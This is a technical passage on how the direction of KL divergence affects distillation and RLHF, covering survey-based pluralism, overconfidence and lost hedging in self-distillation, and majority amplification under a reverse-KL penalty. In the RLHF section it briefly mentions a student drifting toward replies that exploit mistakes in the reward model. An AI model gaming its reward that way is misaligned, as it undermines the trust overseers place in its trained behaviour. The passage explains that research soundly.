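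The direction of KL may make little difference in these tasks, because a student can often match a single distribution over a handful of options. But the survey students remain well short of their targets, so the direction could still affect which errors they make. Skobelev and colleagues prove that two models' chances of repeating an answer differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. The same argument works with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so the bound is no reason to prefer forward KL.

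A more practical reason is that in a small group, an option may get no votes. Such an option adds nothing to forward KL, but it makes reverse KL infinite unless the student gives it exactly zero probability, which a softmax can't do. If each vote is treated as a separate label, then once two people vote differently, no student has a finite average reverse KL to both, even one that can output exact zeros. To use reverse KL, an engineer must first smooth the data by giving every option a little probability, and the result then depends on how much probability is added.

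### A spread of answers isn't a statement of doubt

A student that copies the 80–20 group answers B in about a fifth of its replies, but each reply can still sound certain, as with the bridge teacher. With either direction of KL, the student won't learn to write "most people choose A, but about a fifth choose B" unless that sentence is in the target, and none of the supervisors wrote it.

Jo lists three aims from research on pluralism in language models, called distributional, Overton and steerable. A distributional model gives each view as often as the population does. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable views in one reply, and a steerable model can adopt a particular view on request. The survey experiments mainly train the distributional ability, in an easy setting where the student only has to choose a letter. Jo also trained the student on open-ended game show questions,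 where it had to produce the answers itself. On new questions, about 67% of its probability was still misplaced, down from about 74% before training.

A pooled distribution also mixes people's disagreement with their individual doubt. The arithmetic mean of the 80–20 group has an entropy of 0.51 nats, of which 0.06 is the average supervisor's own uncertainty. The other 0.45 is disagreement, and it equals the constant term in the forward-KL formula. A group whose members all give A 79.4% has the same mean but no disagreement. Votes can't distinguish the two groups, because each person can choose only one answer. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) therefore collects probabilities from each annotator instead of a single label.

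The share of people who hold a view is not the same as the probability that the view is right. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) distinguishes disagreement that reflects diverse beliefs from disagreement over a question with one true answer. Suppose ten annotators judge a factual question independently, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If eight choose A and two choose B, the probability that A is correct is 99.4%. A student that copied the votes would put only 80% on A, so the majority label would be closer to the right level of confidence. On a question of values, there is no agreed accuracy to put into this calculation, and an 80–20 split shows only what share of people hold each view.

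## A teacher that has seen the answer: lost hedging and overconfidence

In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as a worked solution. Suppose we add a line to the bridge teacher's prompt stating that the town's official records confirm 1931. That evidence justifies putting 98% on 1931 and leaving out "probably". The student's prompt contains only the question, which doesn't justify such confidence, but training still pushes the student towards the teacher's confident reply.

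### The solution as privileged information

Privileged information is information that a model has during training but not afterward. It may be a reference solution, an error message from running the student's code, or one of the student's successful attempts. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Vapnik and Vashist, and *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (2026) credits Lopez-Paz and colleagues with linking it to distillation.

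In the usual on-policy version, the student writes a reply from the question alone, and the teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, corrects the reply. The method is popular because it gives feedback on every token and doesn't need a larger model.

Showing the teacher the solution also changes why the student falls short of the teacher. The two have the same parameters, but only the teacher is given the solution, so the gap no longer comes from the student's size. More capacity would not give the student access to the solution for a new question, so the direction of the KL can matter at any model size.

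### Fewer words of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing a solution changes a model's wording. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted ten words that often signal doubt in its replies, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". The last column of the table shows these counts divided by the length of the replies.

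| What the model saw | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per reply | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution's final write-up, without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A reply the model wrote while seeing the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

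With the full solution, the number of doubt words fell by a factor of about 21. Shorter replies accounted for a factor of 7 and rarer doubt words for a factor of 3, so the change in wording explains only part of the drop. The average entropy of the next token also fell, from 0.385 to 0.218, and doubt words in the unguided replies appeared where entropy was high, at 1.34 on average, so the change was more than stylistic.

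The teacher is right 98% of the time, so its confidence is justified. This confidence becomes a problem when a student without the solution learns to write the same way. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct replies it had written with the full solution in view, and separately on 800 correct replies it had written without help.

| Training texts | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC23 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
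|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Correct replies written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Correct replies written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which is supposed to preserve what the teacher does. It couldn't preserve hedging here because the guided replies contained so little of it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, though, because the guided replies were also much shorter, averaging about 2,000 tokens compared with about 12,000 for the unguided ones. The student may have done badly because it learned to stop early.

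### On-policy training and a penalty on doubt

Kim and colleagues also trained models on-policy with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by Hübotter and colleagues. They compared it with GRPO, which rewards correct answers and has no teacher. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO lowered it by about 40% when the teacher saw the full solution, and by less when the teacher saw only the final write-up. The replies contained an average of 21 expressions of doubt before training, 24 after GRPO and 9 after SDPO, as counted by GPT-5.4.

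Kim and colleagues write the training loss as reverse KL, but their settings list a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a compromise between forward and reverse KL. Hedging disappeared under this mixture and also under forward KL in the fine-tuning result, so reverse KL can't be the only cause.

Expressing doubt also seems to matter less when test questions resemble the training questions. With 128 or fewer training problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with replies up to eight times shorter, but with 512 problems its training score fell behind GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues had earlier found that SDPO made answers to science questions more accurate and less hedged, and the chemistry set they used contains only six main types of problem.

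To test whether losing the doubt words causes the harm, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but penalised every doubt word, even in correct replies. The replies became shorter and accuracy fell, but less than under SDPO. This is the most direct evidence that expressing doubt helps. However, "wait" and "check" usually introduce a second look at the work, so the penalty may have discouraged the checking as well as the words.

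Another of their tests suggests that adding doubt words isn't enough to restore the student's accuracy. When they asked the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible, it wrote 31.4 doubt words per reply, or about 10 per 1,000 tokens, double the rate of the ordinary guided teacher. Training with this teacher worked slightly better, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. A teacher that knows the answer can imitate hesitation without showing the student how to find and correct a mistake.

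In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) cast more doubt on the explanation. They gave the teacher six kinds of help with each problem, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. Every kind lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check", both when the student wrote short direct replies and when it wrote long reasoning. Yet training on the short replies improved the student's later reasoning, while training on the long reasoning made it worse. Because the probability of these words fell in both cases, that drop can't by itself explain why only training on the long reasoning did harm. Relaxing the training loss at those words also barely changed how often the student used them.

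Much of the improvement in their experiment didn't require showing the teacher the solution. The teacher reasoned at length before answering, while the student answered directly, so the student had something to learn even from a teacher without extra information. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without any solution raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 when the teacher had the most useful kind of help. They used forward KL but capped each token's contribution to it, so the experiment isn't a clean test of forward KL.

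### Stated confidence before and after distillation

Doubt words are a rough measure of uncertainty because they don't give the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to end each reply with a confidence between 0 and 1. They tested the models on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on requests that require choosing the right software tool.

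The experiments used two forms of self-distillation. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher sees a reference answer from the data set. In SDPO, it sees one of the student's successful attempts. The overconfidence gap in the table is the average stated confidence minus accuracy.

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Gap (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
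| Qwen, chemistry | None | 31.0 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| | SDFT | 49.1 | 97.2 | 48.1 | 48.6 |
| | SDPO | 80.6 | 93.5 | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, tools | None | 64.7 | 97.1 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 99.6 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| | SDPO | 66.2 | 97.3 | 31.1 | 29.8 |
| Olmo, chemistry | None | 33.8 | 83.1 | 49.3 | 49.2 |
| | SDFT | 45.2 | 88.2 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| | SDPO | 63.0 | 94.9 | 31.9 | 28.6 |
| Olmo, tools | None | 54.4 | 91.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
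| | SDFT | 67.6 | 98.1 | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| | SDPO | 68.0 | 98.5 | 30.5 | 31.4 |

Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their own numbers don't support this. Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose by more, so both the gap and the ECE shrank every time. The distilled models remained badly overconfident because they started that way and their confidence didn't come down. (Two of the SDPO rows have an ECE clearly below the gap, which shouldn't be possible for the same set of replies, so small differences in the table mean little.)

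Plain GRPO, where no teacher sees the solution, left the models with a higher ECE than SDPO in three of the four cases. That makes it harder to attribute the remaining overconfidence to privileged information.

The clearest damage was to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen on the tool task, this rate fell from 40% to 8.5% after SDFT, because the model expressed almost complete certainty in nearly every reply. But the same measure improved in two of the four SDFT comparisons and in all four with SDPO.

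The SDFT teacher could also have copied its high confidence from the prompt. In the example prompt for the tool task, the reference answer ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The experiment therefore doesn't show how confident a teacher becomes from seeing the answer alone.

### Does reverse KL have to sharpen the student?

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also argue that overconfidence follows mathematically from distilling a privileged teacher with reverse KL. They prove that a teacher with useful extra information has lower average entropy than the mixture of all the teacher's possible replies to the same question. This is correct, and it is simply what "useful" information means. They then argue, without proof, that reverse KL forces the student to become similarly certain.

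This last step doesn't hold in general. Suppose a student can't distinguish two equally common kinds of yes-or-no question. The right answer is yes for one kind and no for the other, and the teacher, having seen the solution, gives the right answer 99% of the time. The student has to pool the teacher's answers, just as it would pool those of supervisors who disagree. Under either direction of KL, it learns to answer yes 50% of the time. The teacher's entropy is 0.06 nats on every question, while the student's is 0.69, the highest possible.

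If yes is the right answer to 80% of the questions, the results match those for the 80–20 group of supervisors. The student says yes 79% of the time under forward KL, which is almost perfectly calibrated, and 94% of the time under reverse KL, which is 14 points too high. So reverse KL sharpens an uneven split but doesn't change an even one. Even the sharpened student is less certain than its teacher. Real questions are rarely split exactly in half, so we should expect some sharpening in practice.

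Stated confidence is a separate problem. Suppose the model solves a question 40% of the time on its own and 98% of the time when shown the solution. A stated confidence of 98% is accurate for the teacher but 58 points too high for the student. Because the teacher is shown a correct solution every time, it is always confident, and there are no differing distributions for the student to average. Both directions of KL therefore train the student to state 98% confidence.

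Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove this too, assuming that the extra information raises the teacher's success rate above the student's. The proof doesn't depend on the direction of the KL, so switching to forward KL would not change this optimism, though it could remove the sharpening of uneven splits.

### Replacing the confidence with a measured success rate

Zhang, Peng and colleagues propose a fix called calibration-aware on-policy distillation. For each training question, the student makes several attempts, usually eight, without seeing the solution, and a program checks them. If three of the eight are right, the success rate is 0.375. This number replaces the stated confidence in both the student's reply and the teacher's prompt. Training then continues as before, so the student still learns how to answer from the teacher, but how confident to be from its own success rate.

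The repair lowered ECE in all eight comparisons, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. With SDPO on the tool task, ECE fell from 29.8 to 13.3 points for Qwen and from 31.4 to 18.0 for Olmo. With SDPO on chemistry, the reductions were smaller, at 1.6 and 4.5 points. When Qwen was trained only on the tool task, its ECE on chemistry questions was 35.8 with the repair and 59.9 without it, so some of the benefit carried over to a new subject.

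The repaired models weren't always well calibrated. With SDFT on the tool task, Qwen's average confidence was only 0.7 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was still 22.8. The average gap was small because overconfidence on some answers cancelled out underconfidence on others. On chemistry, the same model became underconfident by 11.8 points.

The repair also changes only the final number. The student still learns the rest of its wording from a teacher that has seen the answer, so its reasoning could show no doubt even when it ends with a stated confidence of 40%. A reader who skips the last line would be misled as before.

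Measuring a success rate requires a way to check answers. When no checker exists, Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest counting how often the student's attempts agree with the privileged teacher's answer. This gave nearly the same ECE in their tests. But on a disputed question of values, agreement with the teacher is not evidence that either is right.

### When the teacher follows the student

Many self-distillation runs update the teacher during training, using either the latest student or a moving average of recent versions. Any certainty that the student gains then passes to the next teacher. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, worked out the best possible student for a simpler case, in which the teacher stays fixed at the starting model. Write $q_0$ for the starting model and $p_z$ for the same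 model after it has seen an example solution $z$. If training uses reverse KL plus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best student is

$$q^*(y)\propto q_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\frac{p_z(y)}{q_0(y)}\right]\right).$$

The expectation is the average amount by which seeing an example raises the log-probability of the answer $y$. With $\beta=0$, the formula reduces to the normalised geometric mean. Two equally correct answers keep their original ratio only if the examples raise both log-probabilities by the same average amount. When the examples come from the student's own successful attempts, they mostly show the solution it already produces most often, so they raise that solution's log-probability more.

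Suppose a problem has two valid methods, and the student uses one of them 60% of the time. Seeing an example multiplies the odds of using the method it shows by ten. With $\beta=0$, the best reverse-KL student uses the favourite method 70% of the time. The formula covers only this first round, but we can apply it again with this student as the new teacher and the source of new examples. The share rises to 86% in the second round and 97% in the third. Under forward KL, the same three rounds give 61%, 63% and 65%. A student that starts at 50% stays there under either KL.

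Zucchet and Linderman saw this kind of collapse when they trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the chemistry questions with SDPO. They used the generalised Jensen-Shannon family to move between forward and reverse KL. Pure reverse KL made the student's entropy collapse. An even mixture of the two prevented the collapse when the teacher was a slow moving average of the student, but not when the teacher was always the latest student. They ran each setting only once.

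Repeating the experiment three times per setting with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K gave the same pattern. At a learning rate where reverse KL lowered the student's accuracy, divergences closer to forward KL still raised it. In a single longer run per setting, only the student trained with pure forward KL ended with more entropy than it started with. As long as entropy didn't collapse, the choice of divergence changed accuracy by only a few points.

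Updating the teacher slowly may not be enough to preserve hedging. When Kim and colleagues updated their teacher at the same slow rate, replies got shorter and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. Long mathematical reasoning may be more sensitive to this than chemistry questions, where the model has less need to hedge.

### Lost variety in the answers

Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on science questions in four subjects. The table gives averages over the subjects, with three runs per method.

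| Model | Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

The self-distilled models were at least as accurate as the GRPO models on one attempt, but gained much less from further attempts. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing also raises Pass@16. A model that picks at random among four options has a Pass@16 of 99%. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from varying its answers rather than from being able to solve a problem in more ways.

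The other experiment avoids this weakness. A model had to find paths through a network where several routes of different lengths led to the goal, so the researchers could count how many kinds of route it used. Self-distilled models used the fewest and failed almost completely on networks where the easy routes weren't enough. Showing the teacher more varied example solutions didn't help, so the loss of variety doesn't come only from repetitive examples.

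We can't be sure how much of this is due to reverse KL. Nicolicioiu and colleagues write the loss as reverse KL, but their science runs follow the configuration of Hübotter and colleagues. According to Zucchet and Linderman, the code Hübotter and colleagues released uses an even Jensen-Shannon mixture by default. Higher entropy also didn't mean more variety. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy per token than the GRPO models but lower Pass@16.

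### When hedging is the usual wording

If a teacher nearly always hedges, the hedged reply is the mode, and a student trained with either direction of KL will hedge. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the student can lose the hedging when the teacher hedges only occasionally, as a teacher that has seen the answer tends to do.

Suppose the teacher compares a student's half-finished solution with the correct one. In one case out of ten, it sees an error and writes "Wait" with 90% probability. In the other nine, it writes "Wait" with 1% probability. The student can't see the correct solution, and we assume it can't tell the two kinds of case apart. The student minimizes forward KL by writing "Wait" 9.9% of the time, which is the teacher's average. It minimizes reverse KL by writing "Wait" 2.0% of the time, about a fifth as often as the teacher.

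With the proportions reversed, the teacher writes "Wait" with 99% probability in nine cases out of ten and with 10% probability in the tenth. Forward KL again gives the teacher's average, 90%. Reverse KL gives 98%, so the student hesitates more than its teacher.

Neither student hedges at the right moments, because neither can detect the error. Forward KL gets the overall frequency of hedging right, but to be useful, hedges must also appear where the reasoning is weak. A student may learn to place them there if its own text contains clues of an error, such as two contradictory results. A teacher that sees the solution can ignore those clues, so it may teach the student little about using them.

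This makes the choice of teacher more important than the direction of the KL. Fine-tuning on Kim and colleagues' unguided replies, which contained plenty of doubt, changed accuracy little. The guided replies contained hardly any doubt, so the student would have learned little hedging from them under any divergence.

### Whether calibration passes from teacher to student

None of these experiments tests whether a well-calibrated teacher produces a well-calibrated student. Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured the calibration of their students but not of the teachers, and didn't compare the two directions of KL. They list reverse KL for their SDPO runs, but the direction used with SDFT is unclear. Zucchet and Linderman point out that the original SDFT paper describes reverse KL while its code uses forward KL, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues may have inherited this mismatch. Zucchet and Linderman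 tracked entropy and accuracy in their runs. Kim and colleagues counted doubt words, but a model that expressed too much doubt can become better calibrated while using fewer of them.

A direct test would start with a teacher whose stated confidence is accurate without access to the solution. Researchers would train students with forward and reverse KL on the same prefixes, then measure the calibration of both their stated confidence and the spread of their answers. They would also need students at several levels of ability, because a weaker student that copies the teacher's "80% sure" perfectly will be overconfident if it is right only 60% of the time.

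## Learning from human preferences with a KL penalty

Every supervisor so far has given the student something to copy, such as a text, a set of probabilities or a survey answer. Chat assistants also learn from a less informative signal, which is people's choice between two replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a score and trains the student to score highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. The student is still imitating a distribution, although no person or model has produced that distribution.

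### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually begins with a model that engineers have already fine-tuned on example replies. The model writes two replies to a prompt and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the engineers train a reward model, a network that gives each reply $y$ a number $r(y)$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

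$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Training raises the log-probability of the choices the raters made. This is the logarithmic score again, so the best reward model reproduces the share of raters who prefer each reply. If 80% prefer A, its reward is higher than the other reply's by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The size of this gap reflects the 20% who disagreed, whose choices a majority-vote label would have discarded.

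The last step trains the student (called the policy in reinforcement learning) to write replies with high reward. Write $q_0$ for the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that RLHF began with. The student's distribution $q$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0).$$

The penalty is a reverse KL. Without it, the best student would always give the reply with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters preferred that reply. The penalty also limits how far the student can drift towards replies that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the student directly to the comparisons, without a reward model, but has the same optimum.

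### The distribution the student imitates

We can rewrite the reward and the penalty as a single KL divergence. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log q(y)-\log\left(q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)\right].$$

The product $q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ doesn't add up to one over all replies. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives the target distribution

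$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the student, maximising the objective means minimising the reverse KL from the student to $p^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and $p^*$ as the updated belief. According to *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), the proof is the same as the one behind variational inference, the field where the term "mode-seeking" originated.

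*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes between the student's divergence from the target and the penalty term, which measures its distance from the reference model. The target $p^*$ is a reweighted version of the reference, and it is effectively the student's teacher. A student that can represent $p^*$ would reach it by minimizing either direction of KL between itself and $p^*$. But the direction of the penalty helps determine what $p^*$ is, so it can matter even for a student with unlimited capacity.

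Suppose the reference model is the bridge teacher, with probabilities (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), and 52.5% of raters prefer 1931 to each of the other years, which is a reward gap of 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, the target multiplies the odds of 1931 by $e$, which gives about (0.72, 0.01, 0.27). A student that copies this target perfectly is much more confident than the reference model or the raters.

### Majority amplification

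For two replies, if a share $s$ of raters prefers A, the target's odds are

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\frac{q_0(A)}{q_0(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent formula and note that engineers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Values in that range raise the raters' odds to the 10th power or higher. With an 80–20 split, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both replies equal probability, the target's odds of giving the majority's reply are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The table shows how often the target gives the majority's reply, again with an even reference.

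| Raters who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Reverse KL also amplified the majority among the disagreeing supervisors, but that result depended on how certain each camp was, while this one depends only on the share of raters and $\beta$. Here the amplification occurs even when the student is large enough to match its target, because the target itself is one-sided.

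### What it costs to drop a view

A penalty for leaving the reference model does little to protect a minority reply. Suppose the student keeps only some of the reference model's replies, with total reference probability $w$, and leaves their relative proportions unchanged. The probability of each reply it keeps rises by a factor of $1/w$. The log-ratio is therefore $\log(1/w)$ for every reply the student can write, and so is the reverse KL. Dropping half of the reference distribution gives a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, and dropping 99% of it gives only 4.6 nats.

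The forward KL penalty is infinite if the student assigns zero probability to any reply the reference model could give. The next table compares the forward and reverse KL penalties when the reference model splits evenly between A and B and the student reduces B's share.

| B's remaining share | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
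| 0% | 0.69 | Infinite |

As the student lowers B's probability, most of the reverse KL penalty comes early, and going from 1% to zero adds only 0.06 nats. The forward KL penalty keeps growing as B becomes rarer, but it is still finite at 1%, so it doesn't guarantee that B stays common.

With $\beta=0.1$, a reverse KL of 0.69 nats subtracts only 0.069 from the objective, so dropping B scores better than keeping the even split once more than 53.5% of raters prefer A. The penalty also applies to the whole reply, so an average divergence from the reference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. This is also the divergence from discarding more than 99% of the reference's replies. A small KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a student has kept minority views.

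### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the way reverse KL puts the student's entropy, $H(q)$, and its cross-entropy with the reference model, $H(q,q_0)$, under one coefficient. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]+\alpha H(q)-\beta H(q,q_0).$$

The best student is then proportional to

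$$q_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers ordinary RLHF. Setting $\alpha=1$ leaves the raters' odds unchanged, so if raters prefer one answer to another 80–20 and the reference model gives both equal probability, the student also splits 80–20. Slocum and colleagues call this proportional representation.

Ordinary RLHF with $\beta=1$ also leaves the raters' odds unchanged, but it gives the reference model full weight. Suppose the reference prefers B by 99 to 1, while 80% of raters prefer A. Ordinary RLHF with $\beta=1$ gives A a probability of only 3.9%, while Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ gives it 72%.

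The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole replies. The ordinary sampling temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, so the longer the reply, the more likely the student is to draw a token that makes no sense. A temperature on whole replies keeps them in the same order of probability.

### Variety, repeated attempts and calibration

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether Soft Preference Learning gives more varied replies at the same quality. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and drew 16 replies to each of 500 new prompts. They then paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning achieved a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine pairings. In six, it also beat DPO combined with filters that remove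 unlikely tokens.

The second test was mathematics, with up to 128 attempts per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The number after each method is its temperature, which is applied to tokens for DPO and to whole replies for Soft Preference Learning (SPL).

| Problems | Attempts | DPO, 1.0 | DPO, 1.1 | SPL, 1.1 | SPL, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
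| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

Soft Preference Learning helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, though the best setting differed between GSM8K and MATH. On medium problems, plain DPO was better even with 128 attempts. When Slocum and colleagues added a filter against unlikely tokens to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

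These gains also have little to do with proportional representation. With $\beta=0.1$, a ratio of 1.2 means that $\alpha$ is 0.12, which turns an 80–20 preference into odds of about 100,000 to one. Even at a ratio of 2, the odds are about 1,000 to one. Proportional representation needs a ratio of 10, where $\alpha=1$. Slocum and colleagues tested chat models at ratios up to 11 and found that quality had begun to degrade, so they recommend a compromise between ordinary training and $\alpha=1$.

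The calibration tests used the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters in two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO left the model worse calibrated than before preference training. Raising the ratio soon made it better calibrated than the starting model, at similar accuracy. But when the answer is a single letter, a temperature on whole replies is the same as an ordinary sampling temperature, so engineers could probably get much of this improvement without retraining.

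*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* splits the penalty in the same way, but to make the student's distribution sharper. Reducing the weight on entropy by 5% lowered average entropy from 1.32 to 1.22 and raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 28.8% to 30.7%.

### A re-test on four models

*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares Soft Preference Learning with standard preference training on four small models. Its diversity score averages variety in words, meaning and grammar, and GPT-4o graded quality out of 10. Each cell gives diversity, then quality.

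| Model | Before training | Standard | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 |

Diversity rose on three of the models. On both Llama models, quality fell below that of the untrained model, and on the larger one diversity fell too. Pan and colleagues were testing their own rival method, so they may have tuned the baseline less carefully. Still, the results suggest that the extra weight on entropy needs adjusting for each model.

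Standard training changed diversity very little. This is surprising given the theory, because Pan and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$, so the target raises the raters' odds to the 100th power. Their own method drops the reference model and maximises entropy while requiring a minimum average reward. With their settings, its target raises the odds to the 250th power, yet it produced more varied students than standard training did on all four models.

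These students trained for one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so they probably stopped far from their targets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the related point that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. The million-to-one figure is therefore the target that training moves toward, and a short run may not get close to it. The diversity score also measures variety in the text, and a student can vary its wording a lot while always taking the majority's side.

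### When the reference model leans one way

The calculations with an even reference model leave out a second source of bias, which is the reference model itself. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that it distorts the result even when the reward model is perfect and $\beta=1$. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives A only 10%. The target's odds for A are 4 times 1/9, so A gets 31% and the minority's reply gets 69%. If the reference model gives a reply almost no probability, the reply stays rare however many raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the student's outputs reflect almost none of the minority's preferences.

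Changing $\beta$ can't fix both problems. A small $\beta$ overrides the reference model's bias but exaggerates the raters' majority preference. At $\beta=1$, the policy keeps the raters' odds without exaggerating them, but still multiplies them by the reference model's odds.

Xiao and colleagues therefore ask which penalties make the best student match the raters exactly, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. They derive and solve a differential equation for the penalty. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is an entropy bonus with a weight of one and no reference model. This is Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$.

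OPT-1.3B wrote gibberish when trained with this "preference matching". Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. This is probably because nonsensical texts vastly outnumber good ones. If a nonsensical text has a reward 10 below that of a good reply, its target probability is about 22,000 times smaller. But if there are a billion nonsensical texts for every good reply, together they still get nearly all the probability. The reward model has also rarely seen such texts, so it may not score them that low. In RLHF, the reference model helps rule them out.

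Their working version applies the entropy bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. They then measured the KL divergence between the student's and the reward model's relative probabilities for the two replies in each of a set of pairs. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 nats for OPT-1.3B.

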